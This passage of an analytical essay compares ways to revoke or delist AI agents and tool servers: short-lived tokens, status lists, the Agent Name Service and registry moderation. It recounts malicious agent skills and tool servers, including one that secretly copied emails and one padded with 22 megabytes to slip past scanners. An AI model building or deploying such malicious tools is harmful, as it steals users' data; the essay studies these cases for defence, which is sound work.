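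Cutting off a single helper looks less secure. In Deochake's design, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that helper but keeps sending them to its siblings. Every helper gets the same heartbeat, so a hijacked one could keep working if it obtained a copy from a sibling. The design also makes expiry less dependable. Because the heartbeat limits how long a helper can work, Deochake suggests that the underlying token can last 24 hours. A service that checked the token as usual but ignored the heartbeat would accept it all day, whereas any service that reads the expiry time will reject an ordinary five-minute token after five minutes.

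### A hijacked agent can keep renewing

Expiry works best against someone who has copied a token but can't renew it. The thief loses access within minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes tying each short-lived token to a private key in secure hardware, so that a copied token is useless on its own. Each login also carries a counter, and if the counter doesn't increase, the customer's system treats the credential as cloned and revokes it.

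A hijacked agent, however, still has its own keys and can renew its credentials. The invoicing agent would pass both SPIRE's check of its environment and the counter check, so it would get a new token every few minutes until someone told the issuer to stop. Heartbeats have the same limitation. A hijacked parent continues to send them, and an honest parent keeps a hijacked helper alive until somebody notices the problem. Deochake acknowledges that the protocol detects nothing, and that the time taken to notice a hijacking must be added to the 40 seconds.

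So a shorter lifetime helps much less in a hijack. The invoicing agent makes 18,000 requests in the half-hour before its customers agree to act. Cutting the token's lifetime from five minutes to one prevents at most another 2,400 requests after that.

Supporters could reply that each renewal is a chance to look for trouble. Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, including poisoned memory, unusual patterns of requests and a change of prompt or model. An issuer that received such signals could refuse the next renewal without waiting for a person. In *Agent Authenticator*, the customer's system also compares the requested action with the agent's mandate, a signed statement of what it may do, before issuing a token. If the mandate covered only invoices, this check would stop the agent from changing bank details but wouldn't stop false invoices. The reply has merit,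 but the protection comes from the monitoring and the mandate, and a short lifetime only ensures that they are consulted often.

### Renewal load, clocks and outages

Short lifetimes put a steady load on issuers, since every honest agent has to renew even when nothing has gone wrong. The table assumes that the invoicing agent runs all day and renews each credential halfway through its lifetime.

| Credential lifetime | Most requests after a refusal to renew | Renewals per day | How long an honest agent keeps working if the issuer fails |
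|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 5,760,000 | 0.3 | 80 to 160 hours |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 48 | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 576 | 2.5 to 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 600 | 2,880 | 30 to 60 seconds |

These renewals are for one customer, and an agent with 100 customers would need 100 times as many. Heartbeats scale better, because the parent signs one message every 10 seconds however many helpers it has. Deochake estimates that sending heartbeats to 1,000 helpers takes about 16 kilobytes a second.

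Credentials that expire quickly have to be renewed automatically, and not everyone on the web is ready for that, even though certificates there last for months. In *shorter certificates are coming*, Helme quotes TWCA, a certificate authority that abstained from the 2025 vote. TWCA called the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic and warned that some sites without automation might go back to unencrypted connections. Agent operators are more likely to have automation, but one whose renewals keep failing would be similarly tempted to ask for a long-lived token.

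Clock errors matter more as lifetimes shrink. A gateway whose clock runs 30 seconds slow accepts a one-minute token for 90 seconds, so the invoicing agent can make 900 requests with it instead of 600. The same error adds less than 1% to the lifetime of a one-hour token. A gateway whose clock runs 30 seconds fast rejects honest agents' one-minute tokens after half a minute. In Deochake's tests, a gateway 30 seconds slow extended the 40-second limit to 70 seconds. Clock errors are fairly easy to prevent, and operation budgets avoid them because they don't depend on clocks. Deochake reports that an ordinary computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day if uncorrected, while standard synchronisation over a network keeps it within a tenth of a second.

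Outages are the more serious drawback. If the issuer goes down, honest agents can't renew, and a gateway that checks only expiry can't distinguish them from agents the issuer has refused to renew. With five-minute tokens, the first honest agents would stop working after two and a half minutes, and all would have stopped after five. An attacker who wanted to disable thousands of agents at once might therefore target the issuer. Deochake's heartbeats remove the central issuer from routine checks, but an honest group of helpers still freezes if it receives no heartbeats for 40 seconds.

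Losing the occasional heartbeat does little harm. In Deochake's simulation, when the network dropped a tenth of all heartbeats, gateways refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests, because a helper is refused only after missing four in a row. Tolerating longer failures would require a longer grace period or heartbeats signed in advance, but either would also give a revoked agent more time to act. Deochake prefers to accept the outages, arguing that a rogue agent can do irreversible harm. This is probably right for the invoicing agent's requests to change bank details. But as with status checks, a gateway could be more lenient about low-risk requests, and let an agent with a recently expired token keep checking whether customers have paid until the issuer recovers.

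## The case for published revocation lists and status checks

An issuer can avoid the constant renewals that quick expiry requires by issuing credentials that last for months and publishing a record of those it has revoked. If credentials lasted five minutes and were renewed halfway through, an issuer with 1,000 agents would sign 576,000 renewals a day. Signing a revocation list every five minutes would take only 288 signatures a day, and a gateway that fetched each new list would stop a revoked agent about as quickly.

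A revocation list works only if gateways fetch it. Browsers have mostly failed to do the equivalent for web certificates, which is why supporters of quick expiry distrust status checks. Supporters of status checks reply, largely correctly, that nobody could force browsers to check, whereas a company can set its own gateway to refuse any agent whose status it can't confirm. But the rules of the Agent Name Service, a registry built around certificates, still let clients fall back to weaker checks when its log is down.

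### Lists, queries and pushed sets

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). When a certificate authority revokes a certificate, it adds the certificate's serial number to a file, signs the file and publishes it at an address normally included in the certificate. A client downloads the list, checks the signature and the date when the next list is due, and looks for the serial number. The client has to download entries for thousands of certificates it will never need to check, and it misses any revocation made after the authority signed its copy.

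The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query. The client sends one serial number to the authority's status server and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", with an expiry time. These answers are small but can be old, because the CA/Browser Forum's rules let them stay valid for up to ten days. In that time, the invoicing agent could make 8.64 million requests.

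With stapling, a web server fetches the OCSP answer about its own certificate and attaches it to each connection, so clients don't have to contact the authority. The server can't alter the signed answer, but it can keep presenting an old "good" one until it expires, or attach nothing. Some certificates therefore carry a "must-staple" mark, which requires clients to refuse a connection that comes without an answer. For agents, a mandatory stapled answer that lasts five minutes would have the same effect as a five-minute credential.

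An authority or browser maker can also push revocations to every client in advance. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) showed how to fit all of the web's revocations into a small download using Bloom filters, which are compact tables that never miss an item they hold but sometimes match one they don't. The first filter holds every revoked certificate. The system tests all valid certificates against it and puts the false matches into a second filter. A third filter holds the revoked certificates that falsely match the second, and so on until no false matches remain. A browser tries the filters in order and stops at the first one that doesn't match. The certificate is valid if that filter is odd-numbered and revoked if it is even-numbered.

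The method needs a complete list of valid certificates, which the web has because certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. In 2017, the first download was 10 megabytes and daily updates averaged 580 kilobytes. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) made both smaller by splitting the certificates into groups and giving each group filters suited to its share of revocations. In November 2024, a 6.7-megabyte file covered more than 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones, and updates every six hours averaged 26.8 kilobytes. Desktop Firefox switched to this system in April 2025.

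Six hours is still long enough for 216,000 requests involving the invoicing agent. But a registry with far fewer certificates than the web could push updates much more often.

### Reading one bit in a status list

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Bitstring Status List* (2025) describes a rough equivalent of a CRL for verifiable credentials, the format NANDA uses. The list is a row of bits with one position for each credential.

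Suppose the auditor who certified the invoicing agent gives that certification position 94,563 on the list. The auditor writes the position and the list's address and purpose into the credential. The list must have at least 131,072 positions, which is 16 kilobytes before compression, even if the auditor has certified only 40 agents. Almost all the bits are zero, so the compressed file can be well under a kilobyte.

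A customer's gateway fetches the list, verifies the auditor's signature, decompresses the file and finds bit 94,563. Counting from zero, this is bit 3 of byte 11,820 (94,563 = 8 × 11,820 + 3), the fourth bit from the left. The bit is 1 if the auditor has revoked the certification and 0 if not. Suspensions go in a separate list with its own purpose.

Caching can delay a revocation by much longer than any single refresh interval. If the auditor signs a new list every five minutes, and a content delivery network and the gateway each keep a copy for five minutes, a revocation could take 15 minutes to reach the gateway, during which the invoicing agent could make 9,000 more requests.

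The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Token Status List* applies the same idea to signed tokens, including those used by OAuth systems. Each entry can use one, two, four or eight bits, so a single list can distinguish valid, invalid and suspended tokens. The two formats number the bits within a byte in opposite directions. In a one-bit Token Status List, position 94,563 is the fourth bit from the right of its byte. A gateway that mixed up the formats would read another agent's status, and the error might go undetected.

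An issuer could also publish each credential's status as a DNS record, which would be quick to look up and would need no large file. However, DNS resolvers would keep old answers until the record's TTL expired, and the issuer would have to sign its DNS records to prevent forgery.

### When the status server does not answer

A gateway will eventually check an agent's status and get no reply. It can then either accept the agent (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

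Most browsers that checked at all chose to fail open. Such a check protects users against an ordinary revoked certificate but not against an attacker who controls the network, since someone who can intercept a connection can usually block the status query too. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that an attacker could instead forge OCSP's "try later" reply, which is unsigned, and browsers that received it would go ahead with the connection.

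If gateways fail closed, every outage at the status service is also an outage for honest agents. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and in that time gateways would refuse about 26,000 of the invoicing agent's requests. As with quick expiry, an attacker could cause such an outage deliberately, here by flooding the status service.

A slow status server can cause more disruption than an unreachable one. In November 2020, one of Apple's status servers slowed down, and many Mac users' apps took minutes to open. The Macs would have skipped the check if they couldn't reach the server, but they could, so they waited for a response. A gateway therefore needs a short time limit for status queries and a rule for what to do when the limit passes.

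Lists make this choice easier than queries do, because a gateway with a two-minute-old list can keep using it through a short outage. A gateway can also queue a request and try again later. A ten-minute delay matters little when an invoice is on its way to the accounting system, whereas a person waiting for a web page will probably give up or switch to another browser.

### What a status query reveals

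An OCSP query reveals to the certificate authority which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. A similar query about an agent would reveal a business relationship. If a customer's gateway queried the auditor before each of the invoicing agent's requests, the auditor would learn that the customer deals with this supplier and roughly how many invoices they exchange. It would also notice if the invoices suddenly stopped.

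In *SoK*, a survey of identity systems in which people hold their own credentials, Krul and Ruj (2024) explain that keeping the issuer out of the exchange between holder and verifier limits the issuer's power. Asking the issuer for a credential's status on every request brings the issuer back into that exchange.

A status list hides which agent a customer is checking, because the auditor sees that somebody fetched the list but not which position they read. Lists must have at least 131,072 positions for this reason, but if the auditor has certified only 40 agents, the customer must be checking one of those 40. An issuer that wanted to track one agent could still give it a list of its own. Stapled answers and pushed sets avoid the problem because the customer never asks about a particular agent.

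Access tokens don't raise this problem, because the customer's gateway can ask the customer's own authorization server about every request without telling any outsider.

### The web's record

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) used 74 scans of the public internet and found that certificate authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates. It also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system, and found that desktop browsers often didn't check for revocation and mobile browsers never did. Chrome relied on a pushed list that covered only 0.35% of revocations.

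Speed and reliability were two of the reasons. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley of Google reported that a successful OCSP check typically took about 300 milliseconds, and that the average was nearly a second. Chung, Lok and colleagues monitored status servers for *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018) and found that more than a third had at least one outage. They also found that most major browsers and web server programs did not fully support must-staple, so website owners couldn't yet rely on it.

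Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason, because even an authority that keeps no records of who visits which site could start keeping them by mistake or under a legal order. The cost of running the service also mattered. Let's Encrypt no longer answers queries about individual certificates, but it still publishes CRLs, which browser makers can turn into sets of revoked certificates and push to browsers.

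The privacy lesson also applies to agents, as does the warning about attackers who block the check. Skipped checks should be much less common with agents. A browser maker that blocked connections whenever a check couldn't be completed would have broken websites for users who could easily switch to a competitor. But a customer can decide which issuers it accepts, require each to keep its status service running, and fetch their lists before any agent connects. It can also test its gateway by revoking a dummy agent and trying to connect with it.

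Such a customer would still depend on its software suppliers, because if a gateway product fails open by default, most companies will probably leave it that way.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) has a more complete revocation system than most agent registries. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April 2026 Internet draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, rebuilds the 2025 proposal by Huang and colleagues around domain names and gives each agent two certificates. A public authority issues the server certificate, which covers the agent's domain. A private authority issues the identity certificate, which covers a name that includes the software version, such as version 1.0.0 of an invoicing agent.

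Every change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number and a new identity certificate. If version 1.0.0 has a security flaw, the supplier can revoke its certificate without affecting version 1.0.1. But the operator chooses the version number, and according to *Agent Name Service*, a design document for the system, nothing ties that number to the code that is running.

GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, runs a registry based on ANS. According to GoDaddy's documentation, *Revocation*, an operator revokes an agent by sending its identifier and a reason, such as a compromised key. GoDaddy then adds the certificate to its revocation list and flags the registry entry. Its search leaves out inactive agents by default. GoDaddy also returns a list of DNS records for the operator to delete. An honest operator whose key has been stolen will delete them, but a malicious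 one can leave them up, and clients that use DNS directly will still find the agent.

Courtney and colleagues aim for revocations to appear in the private authority's CRL and OCSP responses in less than five minutes. If a gateway caches the list, the delay can be longer. Customers that accept bearer tokens without the identity certificate must still revoke those tokens themselves.

The revocation interface accepts "certificate hold" as a reason. For ordinary certificates this means a temporary suspension, but under the draft, revocation is permanent. The reversible measure is suppression, in which the registry publishes a notice and discovery services remove the agent from their indexes. An operator who only wants to pause an agent should probably not use the revocation interface.

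### What happens to old versions

GoDaddy has published conflicting rules on what happens to an old version's certificate when a new version comes out. GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (October 2025) described a registry that revoked the old identity certificate immediately. Courtney's *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*, published some time after the registry launched on 31 October, described a grace period of 24 to 72 hours before automatic revocation, so that clients could move to the new version. The owner could skip the wait in an emergency. The April 2026 draft contains neither rule, so both versions stay active and the registry sets no deadline for retiring the old one.

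| Rule | When the old certificate stops working | Requests the old version could still make |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy, October 2025 | As soon as the revocation spreads | Up to 3,000 if that takes five minutes |
| Courtney, after the October 2025 launch | After 24 to 72 hours | 864,000 to 2,592,000 |
| Courtney and colleagues, April 2026 | When somebody revokes it or it expires | No fixed limit before expiry |

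The April draft is the most recent dated rule, so on paper neither immediate revocation nor the grace period now applies. It is less clear what GoDaddy's own service does. *Discover Verified AI Agents*, an undated GoDaddy product page, still says that the previous name's certificate is revoked when there is a new version, but not how soon. *ans* (2026), GoDaddy's open-source version of the system, lists a revocation command and a sweep for expired registrations among its finished features. It lists no timer for retiring old versions.

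Operators should revoke a flawed old version themselves, before its status changes to "deprecated", which tells clients to move to a newer one. GoDaddy's interface accepts revocations only for active and pending agents, so it rejects requests to revoke deprecated versions. It also reserves the reason "superseded" for an internal process. GoDaddy may well revoke deprecated versions through that process, but an operator that has just found a security hole can't rely on it without knowing when it will happen.

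The rule could change again. The April draft is an individual submission that was due to lapse on 15 October 2026, and in June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard.

Letting versions overlap protects customers who are in the middle of a job. If GoDaddy revoked the certificate for version 1.0.0 the moment the supplier released version 1.0.1, those customers would lose their connection over what might be a one-line fix. In the design document, the expected overlap is hours for minor versions and months for major ones. Overlap works well for routine updates as long as somebody remembers to revoke a version that turns out to be dangerous.

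### What the transparency log can prove

ANS also keeps a transparency log, a public record of every registration, renewal and revocation, to which the registry can only add. Software computes a short fingerprint of each event, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single value covers the whole log. The log's operator signs this value. To prove that the log contains a particular event, the operator supplies the fingerprints needed to recompute the signed value, about 30 for a log with a billion events. If the operator later removed the invoicing agent's revocation, the new value would be inconsistent with the one it had signed before, and anyone who had kept the old value could detect the removal.

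A proof that the log contains an agent's registration doesn't rule out a later revocation. In the draft, an agent can attach this proof, called a receipt, to its metadata document, and clients can verify it without contacting the log. A revoked agent could keep presenting its registration receipt, which would still pass verification. Courtney and colleagues' fullest check also compares the agent's current state with its latest log entry, but that needs up-to-date information from the log.

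GoDaddy's open-source version fills this gap with signed status tokens that expire after one hour. A gateway that requires both a receipt and a status token therefore stops accepting a revoked agent within an hour.

The draft's rule for outages is weaker. A client that can't reach the log falls back to checking the agent's server certificate and the certificate's fingerprint in DNS, and it records the downgrade. But the server certificate belongs to the domain and stays valid when the supplier revokes a single version, so both checks can succeed for a revoked version. Someone who can block a customer's access to the log could therefore get a revoked version accepted. This rule repeats the browsers' mistake, even though clients in this system could be required to refuse the connection. The draft also sets uptime targets of 99.9% for the registration authority and the monitoring service, but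 none for the log or for the private authority's status service.

A better use of the log would be to build a pushed set from it. The log records every registered agent, so it supplies the complete list that a system like CRLite needs. Discovery services already subscribe to a feed of log events, and gateways could do the same. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over the feed could delay or hide events, though not forge them. Subscribers could not tell from the feed alone that a revocation had been hidden, so gateways would have to compare the feed regularly with the log's latest signed value and treat a long gap as a failure.

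Pushing would also help with privacy. The draft leaves query privacy to discovery services, and a client that looks up one agent's log entry reveals to the log's operator which agent it is checking.

### A maximum age for each kind of request

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, turn the idea of stricter checks for riskier requests into a definite rule, as part of a payment protocol from the identity company ChainIT. A saved status is fresh enough if

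*current time* − *time of issue* ≤ min(*limit for the risk tier*, *limit in the policy*)

The age counts from when the issuer produced the status, not from when the gateway fetched it. In the earlier example, three five-minute delays added up to 15 minutes. If this rule set a five-minute limit, the gateway would discard the list five minutes after the auditor issued it, however many caches it had passed through.

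Blackburn and colleagues define three tiers. For a small, reversible payment to a known payee, the customer can use a saved status up to the longest approved age. Ordinary supplier payments have a shorter age limit. A new payee, a changed destination or an unusually large amount requires a live check. Blackburn and colleagues don't give the maximum ages in minutes, and the limits below are only an illustration for the invoicing agent.

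| Request | Oldest status the customer accepts | Most requests after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a customer has paid an invoice | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| File an invoice | 1 minute | 600 |
| Change bank details | Live check each time | Only those already past the check |

If the status service failed for ten minutes, the agent could keep checking payments for up to five minutes and filing invoices for up to one minute, but it would have to stop changing bank details at once. When a status is too old or missing, Blackburn and colleagues have the gateway hold the request, send it for review or refuse it, rather than rely on the last answer. This design fails closed where a mistake would be expensive, without stopping the whole business for every brief fault.

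The auditor's status list might be ten seconds old while the security test behind the certification is a year old. Blackburn and colleagues therefore give each piece of supporting evidence its own age limit. They also want the gateway to record which status it used, how old it was and what the age limit was. After a fraud, the customer could then tell whether its gateway had exceeded the limit or the limit had been too long.

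In their protocol, the organisation relying on the evidence sets these limits. That seems right, because that organisation bears much of the loss if an agent turns out to be revoked. It also offers an answer to who should set TTLs, a question NANDA's designers left open, because an organisation with a one-minute limit can ignore any TTL an agent chooses for itself.

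## The case for removing agents from the index

Status lists and age limits protect only customers whose software checks them. Removing a bad agent from the index also protects customers whose software doesn't, provided they haven't already found the agent. A moderator has to act only once, and nobody who searches that index afterwards will find the agent. Supporters consider this the main protection a public registry can offer.

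A recent attack on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, shows how much an index's response time can matter. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers published malicious versions of telnyx and of LiteLLM, a library that AI applications use to call language models. Users and automated systems downloaded the LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. At that average rate of about 780 downloads a minute, quarantining them an hour earlier would have prevented about 47,000 downloads.

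Others, including the maintainers of the official MCP Registry, think a base registry should list nearly everything and leave moderation to the catalogues that build on it. Their registry lists tool servers, which let agents do things like send email, but anyone running an index of agents faces the same choice. This approach is sensible for buggy or low-quality entries but works much less well for malware, because dozens of catalogues then have to remove the same entry and some won't.

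### What the MCP Registry removes and what it keeps

Under the MCP Registry's moderation policy, moderators remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up buggy servers, servers that duplicate others, adult content and even servers with security vulnerabilities. The policy warns users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

Keeping vulnerable servers listed is defensible because most software has a vulnerability at some point, and an honest developer needs a listing through which to publish the fix. ClawHub, a public registry of add-on "skills" for the OpenClaw agent, makes a similar distinction. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* asks users to report malicious or misleading listings to ClawHub, but to report vulnerabilities in a skill's code to its publisher. Keeping a server listed is harder to defend when its developer never fixes a serious flaw.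 The base registry will still list the server, and new users will depend on the operators of some other catalogue having noticed the problem.

Reporting and removal are mostly manual. When the MCP Registry launched in September 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited community members to flag bad servers by filing issues with the project. According to the registry's documentation, publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or domain behind their server's name. Maintainers take down spam and malware by hand but leave scanning the servers' code to others. The same page lists community reporting as a measure still under consideration, which presumably means something quicker than filing an issue.

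The metadata of a server marked "deleted" stays readable. The policy doesn't explain why, but this lets catalogues that copy the registry's data notice the deletion without comparing their whole copy with the original. Moderators overwrite or erase metadata only in extreme cases, for example when the metadata itself is unlawful.

### How other catalogues learn of a removal

The MCP Registry's guidance says aggregators should copy its data about once an hour, and they can request only the entries that have changed since a given time. The guidance recommends keeping each server's status up to date but doesn't require aggregators to remove deleted servers, so they could go on listing them indefinitely. The registry also doesn't guarantee uptime.

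With hourly copying, a removal takes up to an hour to reach a catalogue, and up to two hours to reach another catalogue that copies from the first. At LiteLLM's download rate, a tool server would be downloaded about 94,000 more times in those two hours, although few are nearly as popular. A removal also has many catalogues to reach. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a November census of tool-server directories, names more than 40 official, commercial and volunteer-run catalogues, and it omits the two largest because they block crawlers. Some of those it names are lists that volunteers maintain on GitHub, which may not follow the official registry at all.

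In a GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a developer from the teams behind two older catalogues, NuGet.org and the Visual Studio Marketplace, worried that a catalogue that was slow to update could keep a malicious server in circulation after the registry had deleted it. The developer argued that trustworthiness is one of the main things a public registry can add to a young ecosystem, and asked whether there would be a log of deletions that others could follow without downloading the entire list.

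A maintainer replied that the registry doesn't host code, so deleting malicious code is the job of the package registries that do, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The maintainer conceded that the project would probably also need some central way of handling removals. But the project had no long-term operational staff, so the process would have to be automated or run by the community. Another proposal was to keep malicious entries in the registry with a label, partly so that nobody could resubmit them.

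The argument about package registries holds only for software distributed as a package. If npm deletes a package, new installations fail from every catalogue that points to it, even if the catalogue hasn't updated its own listing. But many tool servers run on their publishers' own machines and are listed only by web address, so npm has nothing to delete. The invoicing agent is also a remote service, as most agents in a public index would be, so an agent index can't rely on package registries for moderation.

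### Removals in 2025 and 2026

The best-known malicious tool server is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi, a security company, found that version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to the developer's server. The previous 15 versions had been clean. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its tool server on npm.

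According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version two days later. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* dates Koi's disclosure to a Thursday. This was evidently 25 September, because the public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared early the next morning. The backdoor was therefore live for about eight days. ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package's removal. Koi suggests that about 300 organisations were using the package and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this is a guess that assumes a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use. Koi also says the tool slowly earned its users' trust, which is hard to reconcile with ThaiCERT's dates because they leave only two days for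 all 15 clean versions.

The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails, as Koi pointed out. A user who noticed that the package had disappeared from npm would have had no obvious reason to suspect that their emails had been stolen.

ClawHub had a larger problem. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. As more people looked, the count rose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

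ClawHub responded by adding automated scanners, and the skills from this first wave have since disappeared or carry a malware label. But Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, found five more malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked between February and May. One of them, OmniCog, had a malicious command at the top of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed OmniCog in March, yet anyone could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers.

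| Case | From release to first report | From first report to removal | Downloads before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About 8 days to public disclosure | Developer deleted it before the disclosure | More than 1,643 |
| OmniCog | Unknown | At least 6 weeks | Unknown |
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes | Unknown |

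### Finding malware usually takes longer than removing it

Package registries now act quickly on reports. PyPI (2025) handled more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. An older study, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), found that malicious packages in several registries had been available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. That study measured the time before a report rather than the response time PyPI measures, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to show how much registries have improved.

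Even a quick first report can come too late. If the 119,000 LiteLLM downloads were spread evenly, about 62,000 happened before anyone reported the package. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, but LiteLLM is extremely popular, and most skills get far less attention. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined 65,175 ClawHub listings and found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment.

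Evidence from skill catalogues suggests that removal works better than detection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, analysed 98,380 skills from two catalogues in January and confirmed 157 as malicious by running suspicious ones in isolated environments. The catalogues removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, but malicious skills had by then gone undetected for three months. Liu and colleagues conclude that "reactive removal alone is insufficient".

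*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a 20 April snapshot of ClawHub. By 15 July, 604 of them had disappeared from the public registry, and the other 23 were labelled "malicious" or "suspicious". This was almost certainly deliberate moderation, because listings ordinarily disappear much more slowly. Xiong and Zhang found that only 2.5% of all listings disappeared in about three weeks, which would amount to only about 9% between April and July. But *From Instructions to Exploits* gives no removal dates, so the 604 skills could have stayed up for anywhere from a day to nearly three months after the snapshot.

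Registries could remove listings sooner if they relied on automated scanners, but the scanners aren't reliable enough yet. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Hiding every skill flagged by at least one scanner would remove 39% of these listings, while hiding only those flagged by all three would remove 446. Xiong and Zhang also had two people review a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Each scanner had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. The most sensitive scanner had also flagged about 19% of those they considered fine.

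Users can compensate for slow detection by waiting before they install new versions. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that stops software from installing any package version less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, but not postmark-mcp, which was up for about eight days. A long cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. A registry that won't moderate heavily could still make cooldowns easier by prominently showing when each version appeared.

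### What outlives a listing

An entry removed from one registry can survive as a copy in other catalogues. Package mirrors, which are full copies of a registry, have had this problem for years. According to *IntelliRadar* (2024), mirrors receive no formal notice when PyPI removes a malicious package. It also found more than 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors, including one downloaded from them over 600 times. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) adds that mirrors copy from PyPI at different intervals, so they can list different packages.

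Catalogues of agent tools seem to be poor at removing old entries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 8,656 of 17,630 entries led to a usable project. *Context Matters* (2026) found 21,800 skills that marketplaces still listed even though the skills were no longer in the underlying repositories.

Entries for abandoned agents and tools can become a security risk if they stay in the index. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 tool servers in six registries, some of which only link to code on GitHub. If a developer gives up a GitHub account name, an attacker may be able to claim it, and the old listing then leads to the attacker's code. The MCP Registry's rule against non-functioning servers therefore also has a security benefit.

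Delisting a tool server doesn't affect users who have already set it up, because a local server is a program on their computer and a remote one is a web address in a settings file. Unit 42 describes malicious skills called "auto-updaters" that add a scheduled job to the computer, which keeps contacting the attacker even after the user removes the skill. Another skill, money-radar, fetched its financial recommendations from the publisher's server each time it ran. The publisher could therefore change what every agent with the skill installed recommended without changing anything on ClawHub, and deleting the listing would not have prevented this.

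Delisting an agent doesn't interrupt a connection that is already open. Li and Gao found a related problem in four popular applications that connect language models to tools. If a tool had been removed but still appeared in the conversation history, the model could generate a call to it, and the application would try to run the call without checking its current list of tools. The call might fail, but a delisting notice wouldn't help an application that skips this check.

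Many agents store facts between conversations, and these could include the address of an agent that has since been delisted. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested how five memory systems handle revoked information. The stored facts concerned company policy, not registry entries, so the results apply to delisting only by analogy.

In one scenario, an old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and a newer rule forbade this. The researchers stored both rules, asked an ordinary question and recorded what the agent did. None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Some failed to record that the old rule no longer applied when they had to infer this from ordinary text. Zep recorded the revocation but didn't show it to the application. Graphiti returned the revoked rule along with its status, and so did mem0 after the researchers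 changed one setting.

In Graphiti and the altered mem0, the old rule ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts only reduced the rate to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the model saw them reduced it to zero.

A remembered address would probably be harder to deal with than a revoked policy. Removing an agent from an index doesn't update the memory of other agents that stored its address, so they would have no revocation mark to filter on and no newer fact that contradicts the old one. They would have to look up the address's current status before using it.

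### Coming back under another name

Removing a listing achieves little if its publisher can quickly put it back. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills, reports that attackers republished the same skill under new identifiers or author names. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, publishing a skill on ClawHub during the first wave of malicious skills required only a text file and an account more than a week old. An attacker could create a dozen accounts in advance and lose nothing of value when moderators banned one.

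The MCP Registry's identity checks make this slightly harder, but a new domain costs only a few dollars. *The State of MCP Registries*, by the security software vendor SafeDep, notes that the checks don't stop publishers from using names that resemble those of legitimate servers. SafeDep also found many duplicate entries, so a moderator may have to find and remove several listings for the same package.

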